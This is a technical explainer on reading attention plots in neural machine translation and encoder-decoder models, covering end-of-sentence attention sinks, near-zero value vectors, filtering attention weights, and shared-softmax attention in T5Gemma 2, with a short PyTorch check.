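Heads with similar stripes can differ a good deal in importance. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) removed heads one at a time from a decoder-only model that handles video, audio and text. Removing a head with a score of 0.76 for attention to the sink improved overall results by 1.36%, while removing one with a score of 0.78 made them 3.91% worse.

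Yoo and colleagues also found that the sink's value vectors were short but had a consistent structure, and they argue that a short vector can still matter. In one test of this, they set the largest entry of the sink's keys to zero, which largely removed the stripe and lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 65.8% to 61.3%. That result is ambiguous because the weight had to go to other tokens, so a head that was previously off may have started adding unwanted information. Their removal of whole heads is better evidence that some heads with a stripe are useful.

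### The head passes on a fact needed at every step

Some information matters for every word of the output. The clearest example is the target language in a multilingual model, which a tag in the input may specify. A head that attends to this tag at every step would produce a stripe on a highly relevant token.

*Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a Russian-Italian translation. With the target-language tag at the start of the source sentence, the cross-attention stayed on the Italian tag throughout. For language pairs that the model had not seen together in training, putting the tag on the source side led to output in the wrong language 9% of the time on one dataset and 13% on another, compared with 30% and 58% when the tag was on the decoder side. On a third dataset, the rate was about 1% with either placement.

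Wu and colleagues link the lower error rates to the sustained attention. That may be right, but their plot shows a single example, and moving the tag into the source also lets the encoder mix it into the vectors of all the other words. Attention to the tag was also not enough to ensure that the model wrote in the right language. With both the source and target tags in the input, the model attended to them about equally, and on the first dataset it wrote in the wrong language 94% of the time.

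Ferrando and colleagues offer evidence from contributions instead of attention weights. In M2M, a multilingual translation model, the language tags contributed almost uniformly across the outputs of a Spanish-English example. Their contribution dropped for proper nouns such as *Mr. Williams* and for *hobby*, an English word that Spanish has borrowed. Ferrando and colleagues saw the same drop for other language pairs and suggest that the model needs the tag less for words that several languages share.

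This explanation is plausible but untested. The figures trace influence through the whole model, so they don't show that any one head had a stripe on a tag. They are also shares of a total, so the tag's share can fall because something else contributed more. A head with identical rows would have added the same vector for *Williams* as for any other word.

In NLLB-200, by contrast, language tags received only 1.5% to 2% of the cross-attention weight. They may still affect the output, because a tag can have a long value vector or influence the output through other positions.

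A direct way to test whether a head carries a fact, such as the target language, is to change that fact and keep everything else the same. For example, one could translate a sentence into Italian but replace the head's output with its output from a run of the same sentence with a Spanish tag. If the head carries the target language, the translation should shift towards Spanish. This test is impossible in a model that translates in only one direction, because the target language never changes. In such a model, a head that passes on the language would look exactly like a head that supplies a fixed bias.

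### The head reads a summary of the sentence

The encoder could also store a summary of the whole sentence in the vector of one token. The end-of-sentence token is a likely candidate because it has no meaning of its own to preserve. The head would read the same summary at every output step, but the summary would differ between sentences. If so, replacing the vector with its average over many sentences should make the output worse, and replacing it with the corresponding vector from another sentence should bring some of that sentence's content into the output.

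The closest evidence comes from image generation. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) studied models that receive a text prompt through cross-attention. Swapping the end tokens of two prompts tended to produce images that matched the prompt the end token came from rather than the prompt that supplied the words. The end token does hold a summary in this case, but the text encoder processes the prompt from left to right, so only the end token has access to all of it. In most translation encoders, every position can collect information from the whole sentence, so the end token has no such advantage.

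Punctuation can play the same role in some language models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the vectors of almost all tokens to zero, keeping only those of full stops and question marks. In the later layers of GPT-2, the model could still answer questions with only these vectors, and its performance collapsed when they were removed instead. The results differed for DeepSeek and Gemma. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in three layers but never both sufficient and necessary, so the role of these tokens has to be checked in each model.

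Some image models have extra tokens called registers, which their designers intended to collect information about the whole image but which turned out to act as a bias. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* replaced all register vectors with their averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest. Accuracy on this task therefore depended very little on any information the registers held about individual images.

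### The head follows position

A head might attend to the first or last position regardless of which token is there. If so, replacing the token should leave the stripe where it is. If a word is added at the beginning of the input, a head that attends to the first position should attend to the new word, while a head that attends to a particular token should follow that token to its new position.

The end-of-sentence token is always last, so it is difficult to test whether it gets attention because of its type or its position. Mutisya and Mugane argue that the stripes in NLLB-200 depend on token type, not position, but they also suggest that the end token gets far more weight than the language tag because it marks the end of the source. Their data can't separate the two explanations. Removing the end token or placing a word after it would help, though the model has probably never seen such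 an input and may behave oddly for that reason alone.

Experiments with fixed attention show how well a model can translate when its heads attend by position alone. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) tests this in English-German models where each self-attention head always attends to fixed nearby positions. With fixed self-attention, the model scored 30.3 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 30.0 for the ordinary model. Fixing the cross-attention as well lowered the score to 21.1. Using a single learned cross-attention head in the last layer raised it to about 28.

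A good translation model therefore needs some cross-attention that responds to content, but one head can provide most of it, and many of the others could follow position without much loss. But the fixed cross-attention that You and colleagues used was a diagonal, so their results give little evidence about how often position causes a stripe.

Position explains where the attention weight goes, while the other four readings concern what the head adds by attending there. So a head may follow position and also supply a bias or read a summary. The checks below for those four readings work on the head's result, because the attention weights can be the same in every case.

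| Reading | Check | What to expect if the reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| The head is switched off | Set the head's result to zero on sentences like the one plotted | Predictions barely change, and the result was short to begin with |
| It supplies a fixed bias | Replace the result with its average over many sentences, then with zero | The average does little harm, but zero does |
| It passes on a fact, such as the target language | Copy the result from a run of the same sentence with only that fact changed | The output changes in that respect, for example by shifting to the other language, but keeps its meaning |
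| It reads a summary of the sentence | Copy the result from a different sentence with the same target language | Content from the other sentence appears in the output |
| It follows position | Change or move the token under the stripe | The stripe stays at the same position |

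## How translation models use the end-of-sentence token to skip the source

Of the five readings of a stripe, the switched-off head has the most direct support in translation models. Much of it comes from Ferrando and Costa-jussà, who studied why attention weights align words so badly. They found that heads often attend to a token with a value vector close to zero, usually the end-of-sentence token, when the next word depends mainly on the target prefix.

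### An almost empty value vector

Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained their German-English model on 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. They repeated the training five times from different random starting points and compared the attention weights with human word links for 508 sentence pairs. In the best layer, output tokens linked to the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark made up 60.6% of the errors with predicted labels and 38.7% of those with fed-in labels.

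They then measured the value vectors and found that the end-of-sentence token's vector had a length of almost zero in every head they plotted. In one of the five runs, the final punctuation mark had the near-zero vector instead, so deleting only the end-of-sentence column from that model's plot would leave the stripe in place. Training therefore seems to give this role to some token that nearly every sentence contains, which need not be the end-of-sentence token.

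The encoder's vectors for these final tokens also pointed away from those of all the other tokens. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conjecture that these vectors hold very little information about the sentence, but they didn't test this. A short value vector isn't enough to show it, because a head's value matrix can map an informative encoder vector to nearly zero.

Ferrando and colleagues later reported similar value lengths in other layers and in the multilingual model M2M. The pattern also occurs outside translation. In BERT, an encoder-only language model, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more weight a head gave to the separator token, the shorter that token's vector tended to be.

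### Why the weight has to go somewhere

Because the softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to one, a head can add little only if its weighted value vectors sum to nearly zero. Head A in the previous section put 90% of its weight on an end token whose value vector was close to zero, so its output could have a length of at most 0.22. With only 10% of the weight there, the length could reach 1.80. The residual connection adds the decoder's own state in both cases, so moving weight to the end token lowers the source's share of the total.

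Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out how short the sink's vector has to be. Say a head gives a token $s$ a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the head's result is no longer than $\delta$. The sink's weighted vector equals the result minus everything the other tokens add, so its length is at most $\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}$. Dividing by the weight gives

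$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

In the previous section's example, the end token's vector cancelled those of two words. The end token's weight was 0.90, the words' vectors had length 2 and the result had length 0.002, so the end token's vector could have a length of at most 0.224. Its actual length was 0.22, just under that limit but only about a ninth of the length of the words' vectors. Cancellation therefore allows the end token's vector to be somewhat longer, but by less as the stripe gets stronger.

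This doesn't explain why the weight should gather on one token, since a head could also spread it over several tokens that each add little. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that spreading the weight this way fails on a simple task. Each sequence begins with a start token that has no content, and one later token is a trigger. The model has to output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, at the trigger and zero everywhere else.

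If a one-layer softmax model gives ordinary tokens noticeable weight where the output should be zero, their value vectors must be close to zero, so the model can't output their average at the trigger. A model with a small enough error must therefore put nearly all its weight on the start token at every position except the trigger. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proved only that at least one layer does this at some position. ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the rest to sum to one, can solve the same task with no weight on the start token.

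The proof covers self-attention, but a similar conflict arises in cross-attention. If a head needs a long value vector for *alles* when the decoder writes *everything*, any weight left on *alles* at other steps also adds to the head's output. The head can avoid this by putting that weight on an end token whose value vector is near zero. Experiments are needed to find out whether real translation heads ever need to add nothing, because the theorem doesn't establish this.

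### Which words send their weight to the end token

Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted how often more than half of an output word's attention went to the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark. The frequency varied greatly by part of speech.

| Part of speech | English examples | Share of words |
|---|---|---|
| Adpositions | *of*, *for* | 49.1% |
| Particles | *to*, *not* | 33.9% |
| Subordinating conjunctions | *because*, *if* | 30.7% |
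| Nouns | *report* | 24.0% |
| Coordinating conjunctions | *and*, *or* | 23.8% |
| Adverbs | *often* | 17.3% |
| Proper nouns | *Burtone* | 16.0% |
| Pronouns | *she*, *it* | 14.0% |
| Adjectives | *new* | 13.1% |
| Verbs | *begin* | 12.4% |
| Determiners | *the*, *a* | 9.4% |
| Numerals | *seven* | 6.8% |
| Auxiliaries | *is*, *would* | 4.5% |

They read the table as evidence that words which depend heavily on the words before them get less from the source. English prepositions fit this reading well. After *thanking Mr Burtone*, a fluent speaker can guess *for* without looking at the German. But the table only partly matches the split they suggest between function words and content words. Determiners and auxiliaries are function words, yet they are near the bottom of the table, and nouns are slightly above coordinating conjunctions. Some of those nouns may be the later pieces of split words,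 which the model can often complete from the earlier pieces.

Parts of speech only roughly indicate how much a prediction relies on the prefix, so Ferrando and Costa-jussà also measured that reliance. They added random noise to the vectors of the source tokens, with a standard deviation of 1% of each vector's length, and recorded how much the probability of the next token varied. They then repeated the test with noise in the target prefix instead. For the surname *Burtone*, the model predicted the first piece almost entirely from the source, and the later pieces from both the source and the pieces before them.

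Saliency scores showed a similar pattern, with *by* depending most on *begin* and *for* depending strongly on *thanking*. At steps like these, much of the attention went to the final tokens, and the attention module's output vector had a small norm.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà show a close match between attention, output length and reliance on the prefix, but only for one sentence. The part-of-speech table covers the whole test set but doesn't measure reliance on the prefix. Neither result comes from changing where a head attends, so they can't show that the model would translate worse if its heads couldn't use the end token.

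### The residual connection

In the 2022 follow-up, Ferrando and colleagues tested the idea on more text using ALTI+, a method that measures contributions from vectors. At each step, they recorded the attention weight on the end-of-sentence token and the residual connection's share of the cross-attention block's output. The two were highly correlated in almost every layer, especially the last ones. They conclude that the model uses the final tokens to skip attention to the source and let information from the target prefix through.

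Part of this correlation follows from the definition of a contribution, which makes the shares of the source tokens and the residual connection add up to one. If the end token's value vector is close to zero, any weight it gains comes from tokens that would have added more, so the residual connection's share tends to rise. The result is good evidence that the end token adds little across many sentences, but weaker evidence that the model sends weight there *because* the next word depends on the prefix.

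The residual connection carries source information as well as the prefix. By the fifth layer, the decoder's state already includes what cross-attention in the four earlier layers took from the source. A late layer whose cross-attention adds nothing can therefore still pass on a great deal of source information. "Skipping the source" describes one head or one layer at one step, and the final prediction may still depend on the source.

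### Heads that can attend to nothing

If the sum-to-one rule forces a head to use the end token, then heads without the rule should sometimes give no weight to anything. Zhang, Titov and Sennrich (2021), in *Sparse Attention with Linear Units*, built translation models that allow this. Their design, rectified linear attention, replaces the softmax with a ReLU and adds a normalisation step and a gate to keep training stable. When every score in a row is negative, every weight is zero and the head adds nothing at that step.

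Sparse versions of the softmax can set individual weights to exactly zero, but the remaining weights must still sum to one. An attention head that uses a sparse softmax can therefore give zero weight to most source tokens at a given step, but not to all of them.

Rectified attention hardly changed translation quality. For English to German, the ordinary model scored 26.9 BLEU, the model with rectified attention throughout scored 26.6, and one that used it only in cross-attention scored 27.0. Some cross-attention heads gave no weight to any source token at most steps. One head in the third layer did this at 83% of steps and tended to become active after the decoder wrote a verb. Another did it at 95% of steps but was almost always active after a comma. Two other heads in the same layer followed the word alignment.

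Zhang and colleagues also paired source sentences with the wrong translations. Heads were then off more often in every cross-attention layer, as expected if a head switches off when the source holds nothing relevant to the current word. They also ranked the training pairs by how often heads were off and checked 100 pairs drawn from each end of the ranking. About 95% of the translations were correct where heads were off least, and about 1% where they were off most.

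Although individual heads often skipped the source, each layer still had at least one active head at almost every step.

These models show that it can be useful for a translation head to add nothing. But they were trained without a softmax from the start, so they can't prove that a particular stripe in an ordinary model's plot marks an inactive head. Zhang and colleagues also mention a softmax model from 2018 that received the previous sentence as extra context. It learned to attend mostly to that sentence's end token, apparently to ignore the context.

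### When the whole translation loses the source

Translation models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent text that has little or nothing to do with the source. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) notes that attention in these cases often concentrates on a few irrelevant tokens, such as punctuation and the end-of-sentence token.

In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) examined 3,414 German-English translations that people had checked for hallucinations. They averaged the attention heads in each of the six decoder layers and noted which source position had the highest weight at each step. In every layer, this was nearly always the same position when the translation was completely detached from the source, whereas it changed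 from step to step in correct translations.

A score based on this difference detected fully detached translations very well, with an AUROC of 0.957. AUROC is the chance that a random hallucination scores as more suspect than a random correct translation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was only 0.672 for translations that were largely but not fully detached, and 0.508 for those stuck in repetition.

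A stripe in one head is therefore ordinary, but a stripe in the average of every layer can be a warning sign, depending on the model. In NLLB-200, the end token takes most of the attention weight averaged over all layers and heads even on ordinary sentences, so its plots would look alarming by the standard of the German-English model. A stripe is useful as a warning only when compared with plots of the same model's good translations.

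A hallucinating model does not necessarily rely more on the end token. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) measured contributions instead of attention weights. The end token supplied 10.8% of the source's contribution in hallucinated translations and 11.2% in normal ones. However, the contributions of the source tokens stayed nearly constant from step to step during hallucinations, unlike in normal translations. The end token's share of about 11% also shows that it does contribute to the translation in some models.

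### The stripe in NLLB-200

Mutisya and Mugane measured the stripe on a larger scale in a study of NLLB-200 published in May 2026. They used the 600-million-parameter version, which has 12 decoder layers with 16 heads each, and summed the cross-attention weights over all layers, heads and output steps.

| Target language | Content tokens | Special tokens, mainly end of sentence | Punctuation | Language tags |
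|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 16.5% | 78.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Kikuyu | 9.4% | 86.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Somali | 13.3% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Luo | 9.2% | 85.7% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

When the count was repeated with 200 English sentences translated into German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, content tokens received 17% to 20% of the weight, so the pattern isn't limited to African languages or to languages with little training data.

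Mutisya and Mugane describe the end token as a default "no-op" target, but they didn't measure value vectors, so their evidence shows where the weight goes but not what it adds. The results for M2M and the German-English models make a near-zero value vector likely. It isn't certain, because one model can have both sinks with small value vectors and sinks with normal ones. In a large vision Transformer, Fesser and colleagues found that the sinks in some heads had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while those in other heads had vectors of normal length and added much the same thing at every position.

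A model can evidently take a good deal from the source while most of its cross-attention weight is on the end token, so the table doesn't mean that NLLB-200 mostly ignores its input. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) applied ALTI+ to the 3.3-billion-parameter version and 164 target languages, including these four. On average, the source contributed 39.0% of the influence on each output word, and the target prefix contributed the rest. That figure comes from a larger model and different sentences, and it divides influence between the source and the prefix, whereas the attention weights are divided only among the source tokens.

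### A filter that can turn idle heads into aligners

To see past the stripe, Mutisya and Mugane use the filter from the previous section, which keeps only the content tokens and rescales each row. If $m_j$ is 1 for a content token and 0 for any other, the new weight is

$$\alpha^*_{t,j}=\frac{\alpha_{t,j}\,m_j}{\sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\,m_i}.$$

If a row has weights of 0.01 and 0.03 on two words and 0.96 on the end token, the filter changes the word weights to 0.25 and 0.75. The filtered plot then makes the head appear to align fairly strongly with the second word, even though the head may have been adding almost nothing.

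The damage spreads when someone averages the heads afterwards. Mutisya and Mugane filter each head separately before averaging, so an idle head counts as much as an active one:

| | First word | Second word | End token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle head, raw | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Active head, raw | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Filter each head, then average | 0.57 | 0.43 | – |
| Average the heads, then filter | 0.86 | 0.14 | – |

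Filtering before averaging the heads makes the layer appear to attend about equally to the two words. If the heads are averaged first, the result still clearly favors the word that the active head attends to most, because the idle head has little weight left to contribute.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on the final tokens to zero and read word links from the remaining weights, without rescaling each head. The alignment error rate fell by 8.4 points to 39.3 with predicted labels and by 6.3 points to 23.5 with fed-in labels. So even when most of the weight is on the end token, the small remainder often favours the right word. This supports deleting the stripe to find word links, but not treating the rescaled weights as a measure of how much a head took from those words.

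A less misleading filtered plot would average the heads before filtering and print the share of attention removed beside each row. If a row is labelled "96% removed", readers can see that its weights of 0.25 and 0.75 are shares of the remaining 4%.

### Checking the study's other claims

The main finding of the NLLB-200 study is plausible and fits earlier work, but several of its other numbers conflict. When validating their filter, Mutisya and Mugane write that content tokens receive 30% to 35% of the attention, but the table they cite shows 9% to 17%. They later write that the language tag absorbed roughly 40% to 45%, but the table shows at most 2%. The table is more reliable because it lists the shares for each language, and they add up to 100%.

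The entropies that Mutisya and Mugane report, 6.50 to 6.89 bits, are impossible as described. Entropy measures how widely the weight in a row is spread, and for $n$ tokens it can't exceed $\log_2 n$ bits, the value when all the weights are equal. The English sentences had 22.4 tokens on average, so the average entropy can be at most about 4.5 bits, and less once the filter has removed some tokens. Even 6.50 bits would need around 90 tokens with equal weights. They also report that the top content word received almost half of the filtered weight, and a 22-token row with such a peak can't have more than about 3.3 bits. Perhaps they computed the entropy over the whole grid of output steps and source tokens instead of row by row, but they don't say so.

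The paper concludes that attention is more diffuse in free generation, when the model writes its own translation, than with teacher forcing, but its scores indicate the opposite. The score measures how closely a sentence's average attention resembles an even spread over the source, so a higher score means more diffuse attention. After filtering, the score was 70.7% with teacher forcing and 53.8% in free generation.

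Somali normally puts the verb at the end of the sentence. After filtering, it had the highest entropy of the four languages and also the strongest preference for nearby source positions. In the study's most ambitious claim, Mutisya and Mugane suggest that the model keeps moving through the English sentence in order while spreading some attention widely to handle the late verb.

This hypothesis comes from plots and averages, and the averages give it little support. Kikuyu has the same basic word order as English, yet its entropy (6.80 bits) and local preference (537%) are close to Somali's (6.89 bits and 546%). Both gaps are much smaller than those between Kikuyu and Swahili, which are related languages with the same word order. The filter may also have inflated the patterns of idle heads, since it gives them full weight in the averages. Turkish and Hindi also put the verb last, but Mutisya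 and Mugane report only their content share in the follow-up test. A better test of whether word order matters would compare corrected entropies and local preferences for those two languages with the figures for German and Chinese.

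## Reading heads that share one softmax between source and target

A cross-attention row sums to one over the source whether or not the next word depends on the source. In a mixed-attention head, source and prefix tokens share one softmax, so the plot also shows how the head splits its weight between them. That split depends partly on the query and partly on the number of tokens on each side.

### Designs with similar names

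In 2018, He, Tan and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Coordination between Encoder and Decoder for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the decoder's two attention modules with a single one that they called mixed attention. It joins the source and target into one sequence, source first, and adds the usual decoder mask $M$ to the scores to hide later target tokens:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}+M\Big)V$$

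Each decoder layer also attends to the encoder layer at the same level, rather than the last encoder layer. The first decoder layer therefore attends to the source words before the encoder has mixed any context into them. On a German-English test the model scored 35.07 BLEU, and splitting the attention back into two modules lowered the score by 1.30 points.

"Merged attention" can mean two different things. Zhang, Titov and Sennrich (2019), in *Improving Deep Transformer with Depth-Scaled Initialization and Merged Attention*, used the term for a module that adds the output of ordinary cross-attention, which has its own softmax, to a plain average over the prefix. At the tenth step, for example, each of the ten visible tokens has a weight of 0.1 in that average. The two parts share only the output projection. The source weights still sum to one. The prefix weights are fixed in advance, so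 plotting them would reveal nothing. The aim was speed, and a six-layer English-German model with this module translated about 1.5 times as fast and lost 0.1 BLEU.

T5Gemma 2, from December 2025, does share the softmax. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2019 design as one of their inspirations, and Biao Zhang is the first author of both papers. For a decoder input $X$ with $m$ tokens and an encoder output $H$ with $n$ tokens, one head computes

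$$Q=XW_q,\qquad K=[X;H]\,W_k,\qquad V=[X;H]\,W_v$$

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\odot M\Big)V,\qquad O=AW_o$$

where $d_h$ is the size of the head and $[X;H]$ stacks the two sets of vectors. The decoder tokens come first and the encoder tokens second, the reverse of He and colleagues' order. The first column of the full array therefore belongs to the decoder's start token, not to the first source word. The symbol $\odot$ normally means multiplication entry by entry, but a score multiplied by zero would still receive some weight, so it is probably shorthand for a mask like He and colleagues'.

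Zhang and colleagues tested merged attention on T5Gemma 2B-2B, a model from the previous generation. It removed 6.5% of the parameters and lowered the average benchmark score from 47.8 to 47.5, a trade-off they considered acceptable. The original T5Gemma has separate self-attention and cross-attention (Keras, *T5Gemma2Backbone model*), so its plots can be read as the earlier sections describe.

| Design | Weights that sum to one | What the source columns hold |
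|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | Source and prefix separately | Last encoder layer |
| Merged attention (2019) | Source and prefix separately, with equal prefix weights | Last encoder layer |
| Mixed attention (2018) | Source and prefix together | Encoder layer at the same level |
| T5Gemma 2 | Source and prefix together | Last encoder layer |

In translation research, "mixed multi-head attention" refers to a self-attention module that mixes kinds of heads rather than source and target. Its heads have different masks, so some cover the whole sentence and others cover only nearby, earlier or later words.

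### What a mixed row adds

Here are two invented heads at the step where the decoder writes *everything*, with the columns in T5Gemma 2's order:

| | start | *Thank* | *you* | *for* | *Danke* | *für* | *alles* | end of sentence | Source share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Head B | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

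A head's source share is its total weight on the source columns. Dividing each head's source weights by its source share gives 0.04, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.10 for both heads, the same row as in the first cross-attention table. A separate cross-attention module with either head's source scores would also produce that row. Only the mixed plot shows that head B's source share is a tenth of head A's.

If $r_t$ is the source share at step $t$, the head's result splits into two parts:

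$$z_t=r_t\,z_t^{\text{source}}+(1-r_t)\,z_t^{\text{prefix}}$$

A mixed head works like a cross-attention head and a self-attention head blended in proportions that change at every step. Each part is the result the head would have produced with a softmax over the source or the target alone.

He and colleagues describe this as the model learning its own preference between source and target context. They compared their model with a Transformer that had an explicit gate for the same purpose. The gated model scored 33.02 BLEU, and theirs scored 33.96 without sharing weights between the encoder and decoder. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared softmax, because their model also had the links between matching layers.

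The source share can understate how much source information a head passes on. After the first layer, the target prefix vectors also carry source information, so weight on *Thank* may bring in information about *Danke*. Weight on source tokens can't bring in information about the target prefix in these models, because the prefix isn't part of the encoder's input.

### Length moves the source share

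Suppose a head gives every visible token the same score. With $n$ source tokens and $m$ prefix tokens, counting the start token and the token just fed in, the source share is

$$r=\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

If a head always gives source and prefix tokens equal weight, the total attention on a 20-token source falls from 0.80 when the prefix has 5 tokens to 0.25 when it has 60.

If each source token instead scores $d$ points higher than each prefix token, the share becomes

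$$r=\frac{n\,e^{d}}{n\,e^{d}+m}.$$

An advantage of $d=\ln 3$, or about 1.10, gives each source token three times the weight of a prefix token. The 20 source tokens then weigh as much as 60 prefix tokens, which brings the share back to 0.50 at $m=60$.

| Prefix tokens | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source share, equal scores | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Source share, $d=\ln 3$ | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

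Real scores differ from token to token, but the formula still works in reverse. For any row,

$$d=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}-\ln\frac{n}{m},$$

and this $d$ is the logarithm of a ratio: the average exponential of the source scores over the average exponential of the prefix scores. Take a head with a source share of 0.80 at $m=5$ and 0.40 at $m=60$, again with 20 source tokens. The share has halved, which looks like a loss of interest in the source. But $d$ has risen from zero to $\ln 2$, so the average source token now counts twice as much as the average prefix token.

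The baseline also changes with the input. T5Gemma 2 converts each image into 256 tokens for the encoder, so adding one image to a 20-token text prompt raises the equal-score share at $m=60$ from 0.25 to 0.82, even if the head does not use the image.

Length dilutes the source share most in heads that spread their weight widely, and much less in heads that single out one word. If one source token has an exponential score of 1,000 and every other token has 1, the source share is still 0.94 at $m=60$.

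### Does the source fade in long outputs?

In *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2023) argue that less and less attention goes to the source as the translation grows, which they call attention degeneration. They studied decoder-only models, which read the source and the translation as one sequence and therefore also apply one softmax to both.

Their theoretical argument concerns sensitivity, which measures how far the attention output at step $i$ can move when source vector $j$ changes slightly. For a source of $N$ tokens, they derive an upper limit for each design that holds with probability at least $1-\delta^2$:

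$$\text{separate: } C\Big(\frac1N+\sqrt{\ln\tfrac1\delta}\Big)\qquad \text{shared: } C\Big(\frac1{N+i}+\sqrt{\ln\tfrac1\delta}\Big)$$

The limit for the shared softmax falls as the output gets longer, while the other limit stays constant. However, the proof assumes that every token is equally likely to receive attention. This is the equal-score case above, so the proof already assumes the dilution.

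The limits are also too loose to reveal much about real heads. For 99% probability, $\delta$ is 0.1 and the square root is 1.52. With 20 source tokens and 60 steps, the two limits are $1.57\,C$ and $1.53\,C$, a difference of about 2%. An earlier line of the proof limits the sensitivity to $C$ times an attention weight, so the sensitivity can never exceed $C$.

The experiments are better evidence. Fu and colleagues added small random changes to the source vectors and measured how far the attention output moved. The effect shrank with each step in the decoder-only model, but not in the encoder-decoder model. Similarly, the decoder-only model had slightly higher word precision than the encoder-decoder model early in the output and lower precision later, which a general difference in quality would not explain. It also stopped a little sooner, after 21.45 words on average compared with 21.85.

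Fu and colleagues then gave the decoder-only model a second attention module that attends only to the source. Average BLEU over 13 translation directions rose from 30.45 to 31.57, close to the encoder-decoder model's 31.86. The gain fits their explanation, but the extra module also made the model about a fifth larger.

These were six-layer models, mostly trained on small datasets, and the result may not carry over to T5Gemma 2. A model can offset the dilution by giving source tokens a fairly small score advantage, because the advantage needed grows only with the logarithm of the prefix length. To keep half the weight on 20 source tokens, a head needs an advantage of 1.10 at 60 prefix tokens, 2.30 at 200 and 4.61 at 2,000. It is not known whether T5Gemma 2's heads learn to do this. The largest T5Gemma 2 model averaged 57.1 on long-context benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 50.7 for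 Gemma 3 4B, the decoder-only model it came from. But those benchmarks mainly make the input long, which raises the source share.

### Stripes in both blocks

A vertical stripe can fade down a mixed plot even when the head's scores don't change. Suppose the end-of-sentence token has an exponentiated score of 100 and every other token has 1. With 20 source tokens, the stripe's weight drops from 0.81 at $m=5$ target tokens to 0.56 at $m=60$. If the weights are renormalized over the source tokens, it stays at 0.84.

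A mixed head can also put unwanted weight on the prefix. A head that contributes nothing could attend to the decoder's start token instead of the source's end-of-sentence token, so the lack of a stripe in the source block doesn't show that the head is using the source.

Fu and colleagues noticed strong attention to the first target token in their decoder-only models and suggested that it might help the model tell source from target. T5Gemma 2 may well show a similar pattern, because its decoder started from the weights of Gemma 3, a decoder-only model, and such models often attend heavily to their first token. This is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues evaluated T5Gemma 2 on benchmarks and did not analyse individual heads.

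A stripe on the start token can mean a low source share even when the head gives each source word about as much weight as each of the other prefix words. If the start token has an exponential score of 100 and all others have 1, the source share is 0.16 at $m=5$ and 0.11 at $m=60$. Leaving the start token out of the calculation gives 0.83 and 0.25, close to the equal-score baseline. Most of the head's weight is on the start token, which may add very little to the head's output.

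### Reading a mixed plot step by step

The first task is to confirm that the weights really come from one softmax. Hugging Face's documentation for Zhang and colleagues' model lists `decoder_attentions` and `cross_attentions` as separate outputs, and doesn't explain how they relate to the merged module. Adding them up settles the matter:

```python
prefix = out.decoder_attentions[layer][0, head]
source = out.cross_attentions[layer][0, head]
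share = source.sum(-1)
total = prefix.sum(-1) + share    # 1 at every step if they share a softmax
n = source.shape[-1]
m = torch.arange(1, len(share) + 1, device=share.device)
baseline = n / (n + m)            # global layers, no padding
```

If `total` is 2, each block sums to 1 on its own and `share` is always 1, so `share` doesn't measure the balance between source and prefix. If `total` is 1, the reading can continue as follows.

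1. Draw the source and prefix blocks side by side with a clear line between them, on the same colour scale. State which block comes first.
2. Print the source share beside each row, together with the equal-score baseline $n/(n+m)$. A share of 0.40 is low at the start of a translation and may be high near the end. For comparisons between steps or sentences, $d$ is more useful than the raw share.
3. Rescale each block to sum to one only as a second view. This shows which source word the head preferred and whether a stripe is really constant, but it makes heads A and B above look identical.
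4. Look for stripes in both blocks, especially on the start token and the end-of-sentence token. Where there is one, recompute the share without it and report both figures.
5. Compare the lengths of the value vectors in the two blocks. The block with the smaller share may still add more to the head's result.
6. Keep local and global layers apart, because they may not see the same tokens.

The fifth step matters in T5Gemma 2 because the same matrix $W_v$ produces the value vectors of both blocks from the outputs of two different networks, so their typical lengths may differ. The model normalises its queries and keys, which limits how much a long key can raise a token's score, but Zhang and colleagues describe no such step for the values. Some heads share keys and values, so one measurement of value lengths covers the whole group. Lengths are only a rough guide, because value vectors can cancel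 each other when they are added.

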